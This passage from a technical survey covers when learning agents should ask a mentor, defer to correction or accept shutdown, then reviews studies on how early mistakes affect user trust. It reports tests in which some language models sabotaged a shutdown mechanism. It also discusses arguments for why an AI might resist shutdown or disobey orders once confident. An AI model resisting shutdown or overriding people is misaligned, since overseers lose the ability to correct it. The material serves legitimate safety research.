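2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance to that situation is more than ε, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also sometimes asks at random, which gives the learner more examples. The second step looks for examples of the same action because seeing a mentor box many similar piles is not evidence that shredding one is safe.

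The rule depends on an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here πᵐ(s) is what the mentor would do in situation s. If the agent copies the mentor's choice from another situation s′, the formula limits the change in safety to an amount proportional to the distance between s and s′. In Plaut and colleagues' example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to treat the two spots as far apart. Likewise, a signed contract and its unsigned copy look almost identical, so an assistant that compares papers only by appearance could shred the wrong one.

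The proof builds the agent through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. An ordinary learner sees the mentor's choice at every step. The proof adapts it to learn from about k randomly timed questions instead. Over T steps, it then disagrees with the mentor about T/k times, ignoring logarithms and constants.
2. The rule for unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each disagreement to Lε. If disagreements are rare and ε is small, the total risk of catastrophe stays close to the mentor's.
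3. An agent that can guarantee this level of safety will also earn nearly as much as the mentor. Its regret is at most about T times the added risk, because one irreversible mistake can spoil every later reward.

If n numbers describe each situation, Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). The agent then disagrees with the mentor about T^(1/(2n+2)) times. Multiplying by ε gives a total added risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)), and multiplying by T gives a regret of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Dividing that by T gives the average loss per step:

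| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Average loss after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁹ |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10³³ |

The limit on the share of steps spent asking falls at the same rate. These figures leave out constants and a factor of log T, which is about 14 at a million steps, so they show how the worst-case limit scales and do not predict an agent's performance. Still, describing a pile by ten features, such as its age, size and sender, would make the guarantee nearly useless. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent records of earlier decisions at the start, so that it has fewer situations to ask about. They acknowledge that the agent must measure similarity perfectly and that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

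### What the mentor has to be like

Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor, but it needs stronger assumptions. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action in every state. A mentor who picks at random among safe actions would meet both conditions.

The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the mentor. It takes an action on its own only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise it defers to the mentor. Since the mentor takes only safe actions, the agent can try anything the mentor might do and find out which option works best. Ignoring constants, an agent with a planning horizon of a million steps needs to ask for help about 32 times. But the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and the proof covers only a finite number of states.

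Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume only that the mentor's policy is one of those the agent considers possible. Their agent is cautious because it plans pessimistically. It takes its most probable world models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best. It defers to the mentor if that worst result is zero. It may also defer if a world model and a mentor model, both drawn at random from its beliefs, predict that the mentor would do better.

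They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds for a wide class of events, which the designer doesn't have to list. The agent always gives some probability to a world that is just like the real one until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero. Nothing it observes beforehand can rule that world out. If that probability is one in a million, β has to be above 0.999999 for the agent to take that world into account. In general, nobody can compute such an agent's beliefs in practice, and the proof doesn't show how quickly it learns.

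*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a simpler form of pessimism. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible. Suppose L is 100 and the agent has learned to expect 0.9 a step. It will try a new plan worth 1 a step only if it thinks the probability of getting −100 a step from then on is below about 0.1%. If the best value it can expect falls to −1, it gives control to a mentor. It also sometimes follows a randomly chosen mentor, with a 1% chance of starting to do so at the millionth step. Over T steps, its regret against the best mentor grows roughly like T^(2/3), though with large constants. It is still an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly.

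| Agent | What it needs from the mentor | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | A fixed rule from a known, learnable family, with choices that carry over between similar situations | Nearly matches the mentor |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes makes the best choice | Approaches the best possible reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | A policy the agent considers possible | Eventually matches or beats the mentor and probably causes no new kind of event |
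| Ebtekar and Cohen | One or more mentors who avoid the dangerous events | Matches or beats the best mentor almost all the time |

Adding mentors to Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can improve its performance but weaken its safety. The agent learns to do at least as well as the best mentor, but it is guaranteed to avoid only the actions that every mentor avoids. If one of five mentors is careless with contracts, the agent is no longer guaranteed to be careful with them.

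### Robots that ask when several steps are plausible

A robot can follow a simpler rule and ask whenever more than one next step is plausible. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that does this. A language model generates several possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each one a confidence score. KnowNo discards the options that score below a cutoff. If one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

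KnowNo sets the cutoff by conformal prediction, a method that uses past examples to control how often the right option is discarded. Suppose a designer collects nine requests about papers and lists the model's confidence in the right step for each, from highest to lowest: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. With N examples and an allowed error rate of ε, the cutoff is the number in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For ε = 0.2, this is position 8, so the cutoff is 0.30.

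For a new request, the model might give 0.50 to the drawer, 0.35 to the box, 0.10 to the tray and 0.05 to the shredder. The drawer and the box pass the cutoff, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the drawer had scored 0.75, no other option could have reached the 0.30 cutoff, and the robot would have used the drawer without asking. Lowering ε to 0.1 moves the cutoff to 0.10, so the robot would offer the tray as well. For an error rate of 5%, the rule would use the tenth number in a list of nine, so the designer needs more examples: at least 19 for a 5% error rate and 999 for 0.1%.

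The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is unreliable, provided that new requests resemble the examples. With a worse model, the system asks for help more often. In a test with a target of 85%, GPT-3.5 favoured some options because of their letters. KnowNo still produced correct plans in 87% of cases with it, but asked for help in 86%, compared with 67% for the stronger PaLM-2L.

An assistant can need a lot of help. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's partly hidden preferences. With a target of completing 75% of the tasks, it completed 74% but needed help at some point in 92% of them. Without help, it completed 38%.

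The main weakness for irreversible actions is that every mistake counts equally toward the error rate. A 15% error rate may be acceptable for choosing a drawer but not for shredding. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating separately for decisions whose failures differ in severity. The desk assistant should ask before shredding unless it is at least 97% sure, so it would need a separate error rate of 3% or less for requests that might involve shredding. That rate would be an average over all such requests, so mistakes could be more common among the piles it actually shredded.

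KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out any step the person picks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removes this assumption by adding a "none of the above" option. The robot predicts the results of several possible movements and calibrates its choice among them. If one movement remains, it acts. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements by hand and learns from the correction.

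Before rating the movements, the model lists what the person might mean. If someone asks for a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", for example, the list covers both left- and right-handed people. This makes the model less likely to choose the right-hand hole just because every movement it has generated goes there.

When a real robot arm placed a cup, people had to intervene in 6% of the steps. They intervened in 10% when a person watched and stepped in as needed, and in 16% when the robot asked whenever several versions of its controller disagreed. For inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order. Each question counted as one step, so the comparison may understate the burden of answering. Another way to reduce that burden is to train the planner so that fewer options pass the cutoff. *CoFineLLM* (2025) found that this led to fewer requests for help.

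### Mentors who are wrong, slow or absent

Most of these guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, so they don't protect against the mentor's own mistakes. If a mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each of 1,000 decisions, a perfect copy of that mentor has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that it may be better not to use an agent at all if no mentor is safe enough.

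A single wrong answer can also lead to more mistakes. An agent that relies on similarity may repeat the answer in every situation it considers similar, and Kosoy's agent would treat a harmful choice by the mentor as proof that the choice is safe. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee stops covering an event once the mentor has caused it, so if the mentor shreds one contract by mistake, the theorem no longer rules out the agent shredding another.

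It is safer for an assistant to ask "What would you do with these?" than "May I carry out this plan?" Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise that a plan leads to disaster, even if they would never follow such a plan themselves. KnowNo has people choose from options it generates, and its guarantee depends on them choosing correctly.

A mentor may also change their mind. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a person teaching a robot to wipe a whiteboard switched from straight lines to a zigzag. The robot kept recalibrating its uncertainty against the person's latest corrections, so it became less certain after the change and asked for more help. Two other methods did not recalibrate and failed to detect that they needed help.

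Plaut and colleagues' agents always get the mentor's answer before they act. If the mentor is slow, the agent needs something safe to do while it waits. An assistant clearing a desk can put the papers in a box until the person replies, but a car approaching an obstacle can't wait for an answer.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent with no mentor. At each step it can follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount, or abstain and earn 0. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts at the first step can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn, and abstaining forever is the best it can do.

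Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, its average regret falls to zero, although the limit on regret again becomes much weaker as the number of features grows. The agent learns nothing by abstaining, so it may keep abstaining in a region where acting would have helped. Abstaining must also be safe, as it is with papers left on a desk but not with a pan left on a lit stove.

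## When to follow orders, corrections and requests to stop

Without being asked, a person may give an assistant an order, undo what it has just done, or tell it to stop. The assistant then has to weigh what the person did against its own estimate of what they want, and the person may be the one who is mistaken.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering a single action and doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. The robot can act before the person can interfere, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing the action and waiting. If it defers, the person, who knows U, either allows the action or switches the robot off.

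Suppose the desk assistant is considering re-filing the person's folders by project. There is a 0.6 probability that the new filing suits the person, which is worth 10. Otherwise they can't find anything, which is worth −12. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. Deferring to someone who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because they allow the re-filing only when it suits them.

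In general, the gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. In the example, Δ is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always judges correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. The person's decision works like the answer to a question that the robot loses nothing by asking. A random interruption has no such value, so if lightning stopped the assistant half the time, waiting for it would be worth only 0.6.

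Now suppose the person errs at rate ε, either blocking a good re-filing or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 12 × ε = 6 − 10.8ε

This is better than acting only while ε is below 4.8/10.8, or about 0.44. The limit becomes much stricter as the assistant learns:

| Probability that re-filing suits the person | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the error rate is below |
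|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 8 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

At first, the assistant should defer to a person who is wrong one time in ten. By the end of the learning period, it gains more by acting, even though the person's judgment is as good as before. If waiting for approval also loses 3 for the interruption, acting is already better at 0.8, even if the person is never wrong. In practice, an assistant can often start work and let the person interrupt, but the game doesn't include this option.

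In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extend the result to any belief and let the person's error rate depend on whether the action is good. If the probability that re-filing is good is 0.95, a person who blocks 10% of good re-filings lowers the value of deferring by 0.95, and one who allows 10% of bad ones lowers it by 0.06. A confident assistant therefore loses much more by deferring to someone who refuses out of habit than by deferring to someone who approves too easily.

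Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a noisily rational person, who errs less when more is at stake. With β = 5, this person would block a good re-filing 12% of the time and allow a bad one 8% of the time, so deferring is worth 4.9. If every payoff were a tenth as large, they would err about 45% of the time, and deferring would be no better than acting. For a belief about U that follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

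Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the case for deferring, but only if the person is more likely to approve better actions than worse ones. In one of the paper's examples, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the child is a poor judge.

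Designers can't solve this by making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. With exaggerated uncertainty, it deferred more but was less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

A person can also make a bad decision because they lack a fact that the assistant has. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) shows that when the assistant asks such a person, they may shut down a good proposal. If the desk assistant wants to re-file the folders because an email announced the end of a project, it should include the email with its proposal.

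### What an obedient robot gives up

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a long series of orders. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, R = θ · φ(a), and only the person knows the weights θ. The paper measures two things:

- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered.
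- The autonomy advantage is the average of R(robot's action) − R(ordered action).

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can gain only by sometimes disobeying. The best robot infers θ, the person's preferences, from all the orders so far and takes the action best for its average estimate of θ. Milli and colleagues prove that its advantage is never negative, and that it obeys every order only if the person always gives the best one. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are right. It eventually gains most from people who make many mistakes, but their orders are weaker evidence about θ, so the gain takes longer to appear.

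Milli and colleagues drew ten weights for each simulated person from a standard normal distribution. Every round offered ten actions, each with ten features drawn in the same way, and the person was noisily rational with β = 2. No action affected later rounds, so the results don't cover orders with lasting consequences.

Computing the average θ can be slow, so the paper also studies a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the person's orders most probable. This robot follows the person's first order whenever some θ would make that order the best choice. Multiplying such a θ by a larger number makes a noisily rational person more certain to give the order. With a large enough multiple, the order is more probable than all the alternatives together, so it is also the best action under that θ. No other robot that acts on an estimate of θ follows more first orders.

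A wrong value of β only rescales this robot's estimate and leaves the ranking of actions the same, so it doesn't change the robot's behaviour. The robot is this robust because it ignores any prior belief about the person, but that can also be dangerous. For example, it would obey a mistaken first order to shred a signed contract.

### Missing and surplus features

Some orders look wrong under every set of preferences the assistant can represent. Suppose there are two piles on the desk, and the only feature the assistant considers is how many piles it clears. It should then clear both if clearing piles is good and neither if clearing piles is bad. If the person orders it to clear only the left pile, the assistant disobeys, because no weight on that feature makes clearing one pile the best choice. With a separate feature for each pile, it could infer that the person wants to keep the pile on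 the right.

The simulations showed the same pattern. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the correct list, but eventually reached the highest possible advantage. Extra features give a robot more ways to make sense of an order, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

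They also propose a test for missing features:

1. For a set number of rounds, the robot obeys every order.
2. For each of these orders, it calculates the maximum-likelihood θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action.
3. If it would have done so nearly every time, it starts acting on its own estimate. Otherwise it keeps obeying.

With ten features and ten random actions, every action is best for some θ, so a robot that knows all the features always passes the test. A robot that knows only one feature can justify two of the ten actions, those with the most and the least of that feature. In the simulations, a robot that used its first ten orders as a test earned more than a robot that skipped the test when features were missing, and earned as much when none were.

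The test can miss a feature that coincides with a known one. If every paper the person keeps in the first week is both recent and signed, the assistant can explain all their orders by date alone. It would pass the test but later throw away an old signed contract that the person wants to keep.

### People who err or can't choose

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot that has to learn a person's tastes before it decides whether to defer. The person sends it a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The main result is still that a robot that doesn't represent its own uncertainty never defers if the person sometimes errs. In 1,000 simulated runs with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three robots that kept a range of possible tastes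 sometimes deferred, and they differed little from one another, so even a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

A person may also have no settled preference between two options because each is better in a different way. Filing by project might make daily work easier, while filing by date makes taxes easier. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who has to choose between such options will look irrational to the robot, since they may choose differently on different days. If the choice is effectively a coin toss, an assistant that assumes one option must be better will estimate that the person's error rate is 0.5. That is above the limit of 0.44, so the assistant would stop deferring to a person who has made no mistake. The paper proposes letting people answer that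 they can't choose, and having the assistant learn several scales of value instead of one.

The same paper treats an order to shut down differently from other preferences. It gives the order lexical priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. If ignoring a request to stop carried an ordinary penalty of 100, an assistant would still ignore it to finish a task worth 101. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence.

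*The Oversight Game* (2025) also looks for a reason to defer that does not depend on uncertainty about the person's preferences. In its model, an AI learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. The off-switch game is a special case of this model.

### An assistant that has finished learning

An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want loses that reason once it is no longer uncertain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this can make an AI resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain. Suppose an AI doesn't know which of two utility functions is right, and a compromise between them would score 4 on either. The people know which one is right and would score 6 if they shut down the AI and did the work themselves. Given only these two choices, the AI prefers to be shut down. But it prefers to avoid shutdown if it expects to score 9 by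 studying the people and then acting on what it learns.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Designers can't easily avoid this problem by making the robot believe that it can't learn from people. The robot defers because it believes people's behaviour reflects the right utility function, and that same belief lets it learn by watching them.

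One reply is that a score of 9 is better for the people too, if the AI has learned their preferences correctly. The objection is therefore strongest when the AI's starting belief leaves out what they really want, because more evidence then only makes the AI confident in something wrong. According to Arbital, the problem would largely go away if designers knew how to choose a starting belief that reliably led to the right values, but nobody does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related criticism by Carey, that an agent with a wrong starting belief about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even inside an assistance game.

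The reply is sound but incomplete, because people need an off switch most when the AI's model of them is wrong. If an assistant must still accept requests to stop after the learning period, it needs a reason besides uncertainty, such as the lexical priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose.

### A correction the robot can't take in

A robot can become impossible to correct long before it has finished learning, like the block-building robot that started out too confident in the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show when this happens in general. Suppose a move is one of k equally good moves towards the person's true goal and one of m towards the only other possible goal. If the robot assumes the person works as if alone, seeing the move can raise the probability of the true goal from b to no more than

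m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

This limit applies even if the person never makes a mistake.

In their solution, the robot reasons in stages. It imagines a person who works as if alone, then a simple robot that learns from that person, and then a person who chooses moves with the simple robot's reaction in mind. It interprets the real person's move as if that person were reasoning in this last way. The side block then clearly signals the shape that needs it most.

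Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this is the best possible strategy in what they call action-separable games. In these games, each goal has signalling moves that no other goal shares, and the person loses nothing by making them. The robot can identify the goal from one such move, whatever it believed beforehand. The calculation is also fast, taking time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

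The proof assumes a known, finite list of goals, a starting belief that both players know, and a person who is perfectly rational in the limit. That last assumption matters most when the robot starts out confident. On the paper's rationality scale, higher numbers mean fewer mistakes. If the imagined robot's rationality is set at 1, the paper's formulas imply that the person's must be just over 1 to persuade the robot from a starting probability of 0.3, and about 270 from a starting probability of 0.01.

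A person who isn't trying to signal could also mislead the robot. Someone who wants the L and builds as if alone will place the side block half the time, and the robot will then confidently build the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot responds more to the person's actions even if its model of them is inaccurate. This helps only people who know how it will respond.

### What a correction shows beyond the act itself

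When a person undoes some of the assistant's work, the assistant should infer what preferences would have led them to do so and apply those to the rest of its work. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that could, by doing this, remove a whole row of excess blocks after the person broke one.

Suppose the desk assistant has boxed five invoices, and the person takes one out. The assistant considers three explanations: they want all the invoices on the desk (probability 0.3), they want only this one there (0.2), or the box is fine and they just need to check something (0.5). If they would take this invoice out with probability 0.6 under either of the first two explanations and 0.05 under the third, the probability that they want all five on the desk rises from 0.3 to 0.55.

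The assistant can also learn from what the person leaves alone. Suppose someone who wanted all the invoices would stop after taking out one only 20% of the time. If this person does stop after one, the probability that all five belong on the desk falls to 0.20. The most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.66, is that they want only this one. The assistant should therefore wait until the person has finished before it empties the box.

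Physical corrections are harder to interpret because one movement changes many things. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of someone who drags a robot arm away from a laptop, which also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. A robot that learns from all of these changes will pick up preferences the person doesn't have. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes a robot that learns about only one aspect of the task from each correction. In simulations where the person's corrections were noisy, it avoided changing things that were already right, unlike a robot that learned from every aspect. In a study with real users, learning one aspect at a time seemed more useful when the task was complex and several things needed correcting.

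Ngui and colleagues propose that the person move the laptop instead. The robot repeats the same motion, and the person rearranges the scene until that motion is acceptable, so only the objects they moved can explain why it became acceptable. In a simulated test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the programs could tell from corrections to the arm that only the laptop mattered. With corrections to the scene, one program learned this fairly accurately, while the others avoided too wide an area or failed. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it isn't yet clear whether ordinary users would find this natural.

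Several corrections can also form a single message. If a person moves a lamp, that correction alone suggests that they disliked where it was. If they then put a stack of folders in its place, they may have moved the lamp only to make room. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li and Canberk, 2021) compared a robot that interpreted corrections as a sequence with one that treated each separately and one that looked only at the final result. In remote and in-person experiments, people were best able to convey what they wanted to the robot that considered the sequence.

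Sometimes a correction doesn't fit any preference the assistant can represent. The assistant should then leave the correction in place but avoid generalising from it, since the person may be responding to something the assistant doesn't model.

### When an order looks wrong

Suppose the assistant thinks re-filing would suit the person, but they order it to leave the folders alone. If 5% of their orders are mistakes, Bayes' rule gives these results:

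| Belief before the order | Belief after the order | Value of re-filing anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.07 | −10.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 6.5 |

If an order looks wrong early in the learning period, the assistant is much more likely to be missing information than the person is to be mistaken. The assistant should follow the order and check whether it has left out something that would explain it. But if the order's effects can't be undone, the assistant should confirm it first. Suppose the person orders the assistant to shred a pile that it thought had only a 0.4 probability of being junk. The order raises this to 0.93, but shredding at once is worth only 2.0 on average, while confirming first is worth 6.3, even after subtracting 3 for the interruption.

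Late in the period, the calculation can favour disobedience, as in the last row of the table, but only if the assistant's confidence is justified. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its model leaves out something important, in which case the probability that re-filing suits the person is only 0.6. Its belief before the order should then be 0.95 instead of 0.99, and it should obey. Since the assistant can rarely rule out such a gap, it should leave the folders alone, explain its doubt and ask whether the person meant the order. If they repeat it, and a second mistake would be independent of the first, even the assistant that started at 0.99 should lower its belief to 0.22 and obey. Repetition is weaker evidence if the person is misinformed, because they will probably make the same mistake twice unless the assistant tells them what it knows.

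A request to stop needs less thought, because the assistant can usually resume the work later. It should stop first and raise any doubts afterwards. If stopping at once would do damage, for example halfway through replacing a file, it should continue only to the nearest safe point.

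## What early mistakes do to trust and feedback

The off-switch calculations assumed that a person judges the assistant equally well throughout the learning period, but early experience can change how they judge it. Someone whose contract was shredded in the first week may reject good suggestions for months, and someone who saw ten good decisions in a row may stop checking. In both cases, the assistant can no longer interpret the person's reactions as it did at the start.

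Researchers usually study the effect of early mistakes by looking at trust, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. To separate the effect of the mistakes' timing from the effect of their number, an experiment has to show people the same mistakes at different points in the interaction.

### The same errors in a different order

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, had 111 people review 40 labelled photographs of insects and similar animals. An entomologist had written the labels, 19 of them right and 21 wrong, but the study presented them as the output of an image classifier. About half of the people had studied entomology for at least a year at university, and the others knew little about it. Within each group, half saw all the correct labels first and half saw all the wrong ones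 first. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

The order affected trust only among the experts, and those who saw the errors first reported much lower average trust than any other group. The test results imply a partial eta squared (ηp²) of 0.14 for order and 0.20 for the interaction between order and expertise. This measure is the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, and by convention 0.14 or more is large. Of the 27 experts who saw the errors first, 11 said they did not trust the system at all, and 5 said their trust had fallen even though the labels had improved. Novices trusted the classifier in either order and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not recognise many of the errors.

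However, average ratings exaggerate the effect of first impressions. Suppose an unbiased expert reported, after every five photographs, the share of labels that had been right so far. The eight reports would average 80% with the correct labels first and 17% with the wrong labels first, although both series would end at 47.5%. The accuracy estimates people gave at the end are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same photographs. The experts' estimates still depended on the order, with an implied ηp² of 0.12 for order overall. On a final trust questionnaire, the effect of order fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

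In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested 110 students with a working system that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules. Four rules involved things the system detected well and four involved things it detected badly, and each student worked through one set before the other. About half the students also saw explanations of the system's answers.

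Students who saw the system's weaknesses first underestimated how well it detected what it was good at (ηp² = 0.056). But they also made fewer mistakes about the rules (ηp² = 0.058), apparently because they relied more on themselves. Students who saw its strengths first judged those strengths more accurately but accepted too many wrong answers.

### Several sessions and moving robots

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions, held two days apart. In each session, people looked for two homes on a housing website and could ask a system for a suggestion. They earned a small bonus for finding the right home. Within a session, the advice was either always right or always wrong, which gave eight sequences across the three sessions. The trust results exclude 26 people who never used the system.

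The sequence had a large effect on trust (ηp² = 0.47). Among people who had only one good session, average trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last (p = 0.013). Among people who had two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. When people got bad advice in the first session and good advice in the next two, their trust rose after each good session.

The result for one good session has the same weakness as the experts' average ratings, because a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only one. People's behavior suggests that they paid close attention to the current advice. After opening a suggestion, they submitted it 62% of the time when the advice was good and 15% when it was bad. Among people who got bad advice every time, the share who opened a suggestion fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last.

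Desai, Yanco and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which operators guided a robot along a course while doing other tasks (summarised by Yanco in *Designing Robots for Humans*). The robot's autonomous mode became unreliable at different points in the run. Twelve people did the main version, and another 16 did a version that also showed signals about how well the robot was working. Ratings during the run showed that early drops in reliability affected trust differently from middle or late ones, a difference that a questionnaire after the run could hide. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the early drops as more damaging.

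The size of the effect is uncertain because so few people took part. Operators may also judge themselves along with the robot. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance.

### Experiments in which trust recovers

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, found much quicker recovery. They showed 326 online participants a video of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Some people saw it succeed at once. Others saw one of five failures, and about half of that group then saw it complete the task in the same video. Before and after the video, each person bet $2 of their payment on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss.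 Their choice and stated confidence gave a score from −5 (great confidence in the coin) to +5 (great confidence in the robot).

| What the robot did | Change in score after the failure alone | Change if it then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
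| Succeeded at once | – | +1.31 |

Once the robot had succeeded, an earlier failure made no detectable difference to the score (p = 0.54). But with only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Success after a failed grip raised the score by 1.08 less than immediate success did (margin of error about ±1.9).

Everyone then watched the robot succeed twice more, and afterward 95% bet on it with at least moderate confidence. People whose first video showed only a failure still scored lower than the others (3.88 against 4.58). But the others had also seen one more success, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure.

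The thermos result is the most relevant to an assistant that is learning preferences. Throwing away a reusable thermos is a mistake about what someone wants, yet 42% of the people who saw it counted it as a success. But none of them owned the thermos, and the bets measured whether people expected the robot to finish its task, not whether they would let it handle their own belongings.

In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson tested robots that physically cared for people. Ten younger adults, with a median age of 26, had one robot wipe shaving cream off a leg and another feed them with a spoon. Nine older adults, with a median age of 83, tried only the feeding robot. Each task had nine trials. The first three went well, and the other six included three deliberate errors, such as stopping too soon or flinging food at the person.

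In the bathing task, the younger adults' ratings of the robot's reliability and competence fell when the errors began, then returned almost to their starting level even though the errors continued. In the feeding task, their ratings fell and stayed low. The older adults' ratings did not change significantly, and only four of the nine mentioned any errors. When they discussed using or buying the robot, they mostly talked about other things, such as the value of human contact. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the age groups, but the groups were too small to settle whether older people are more forgiving.

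Late mistakes may even harm trust the most. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched a classifier check 14 images for threats, either in a military setting or on social media. The classifier either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, when the mistake was severe and came last. The interaction between severity and timing was small to medium (ηp² = 0.04). Among people who had seen a mistake, the effect of timing was still barely significant (p = 0.047), but the interaction was not (p = 0.08).

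### Why the results disagree

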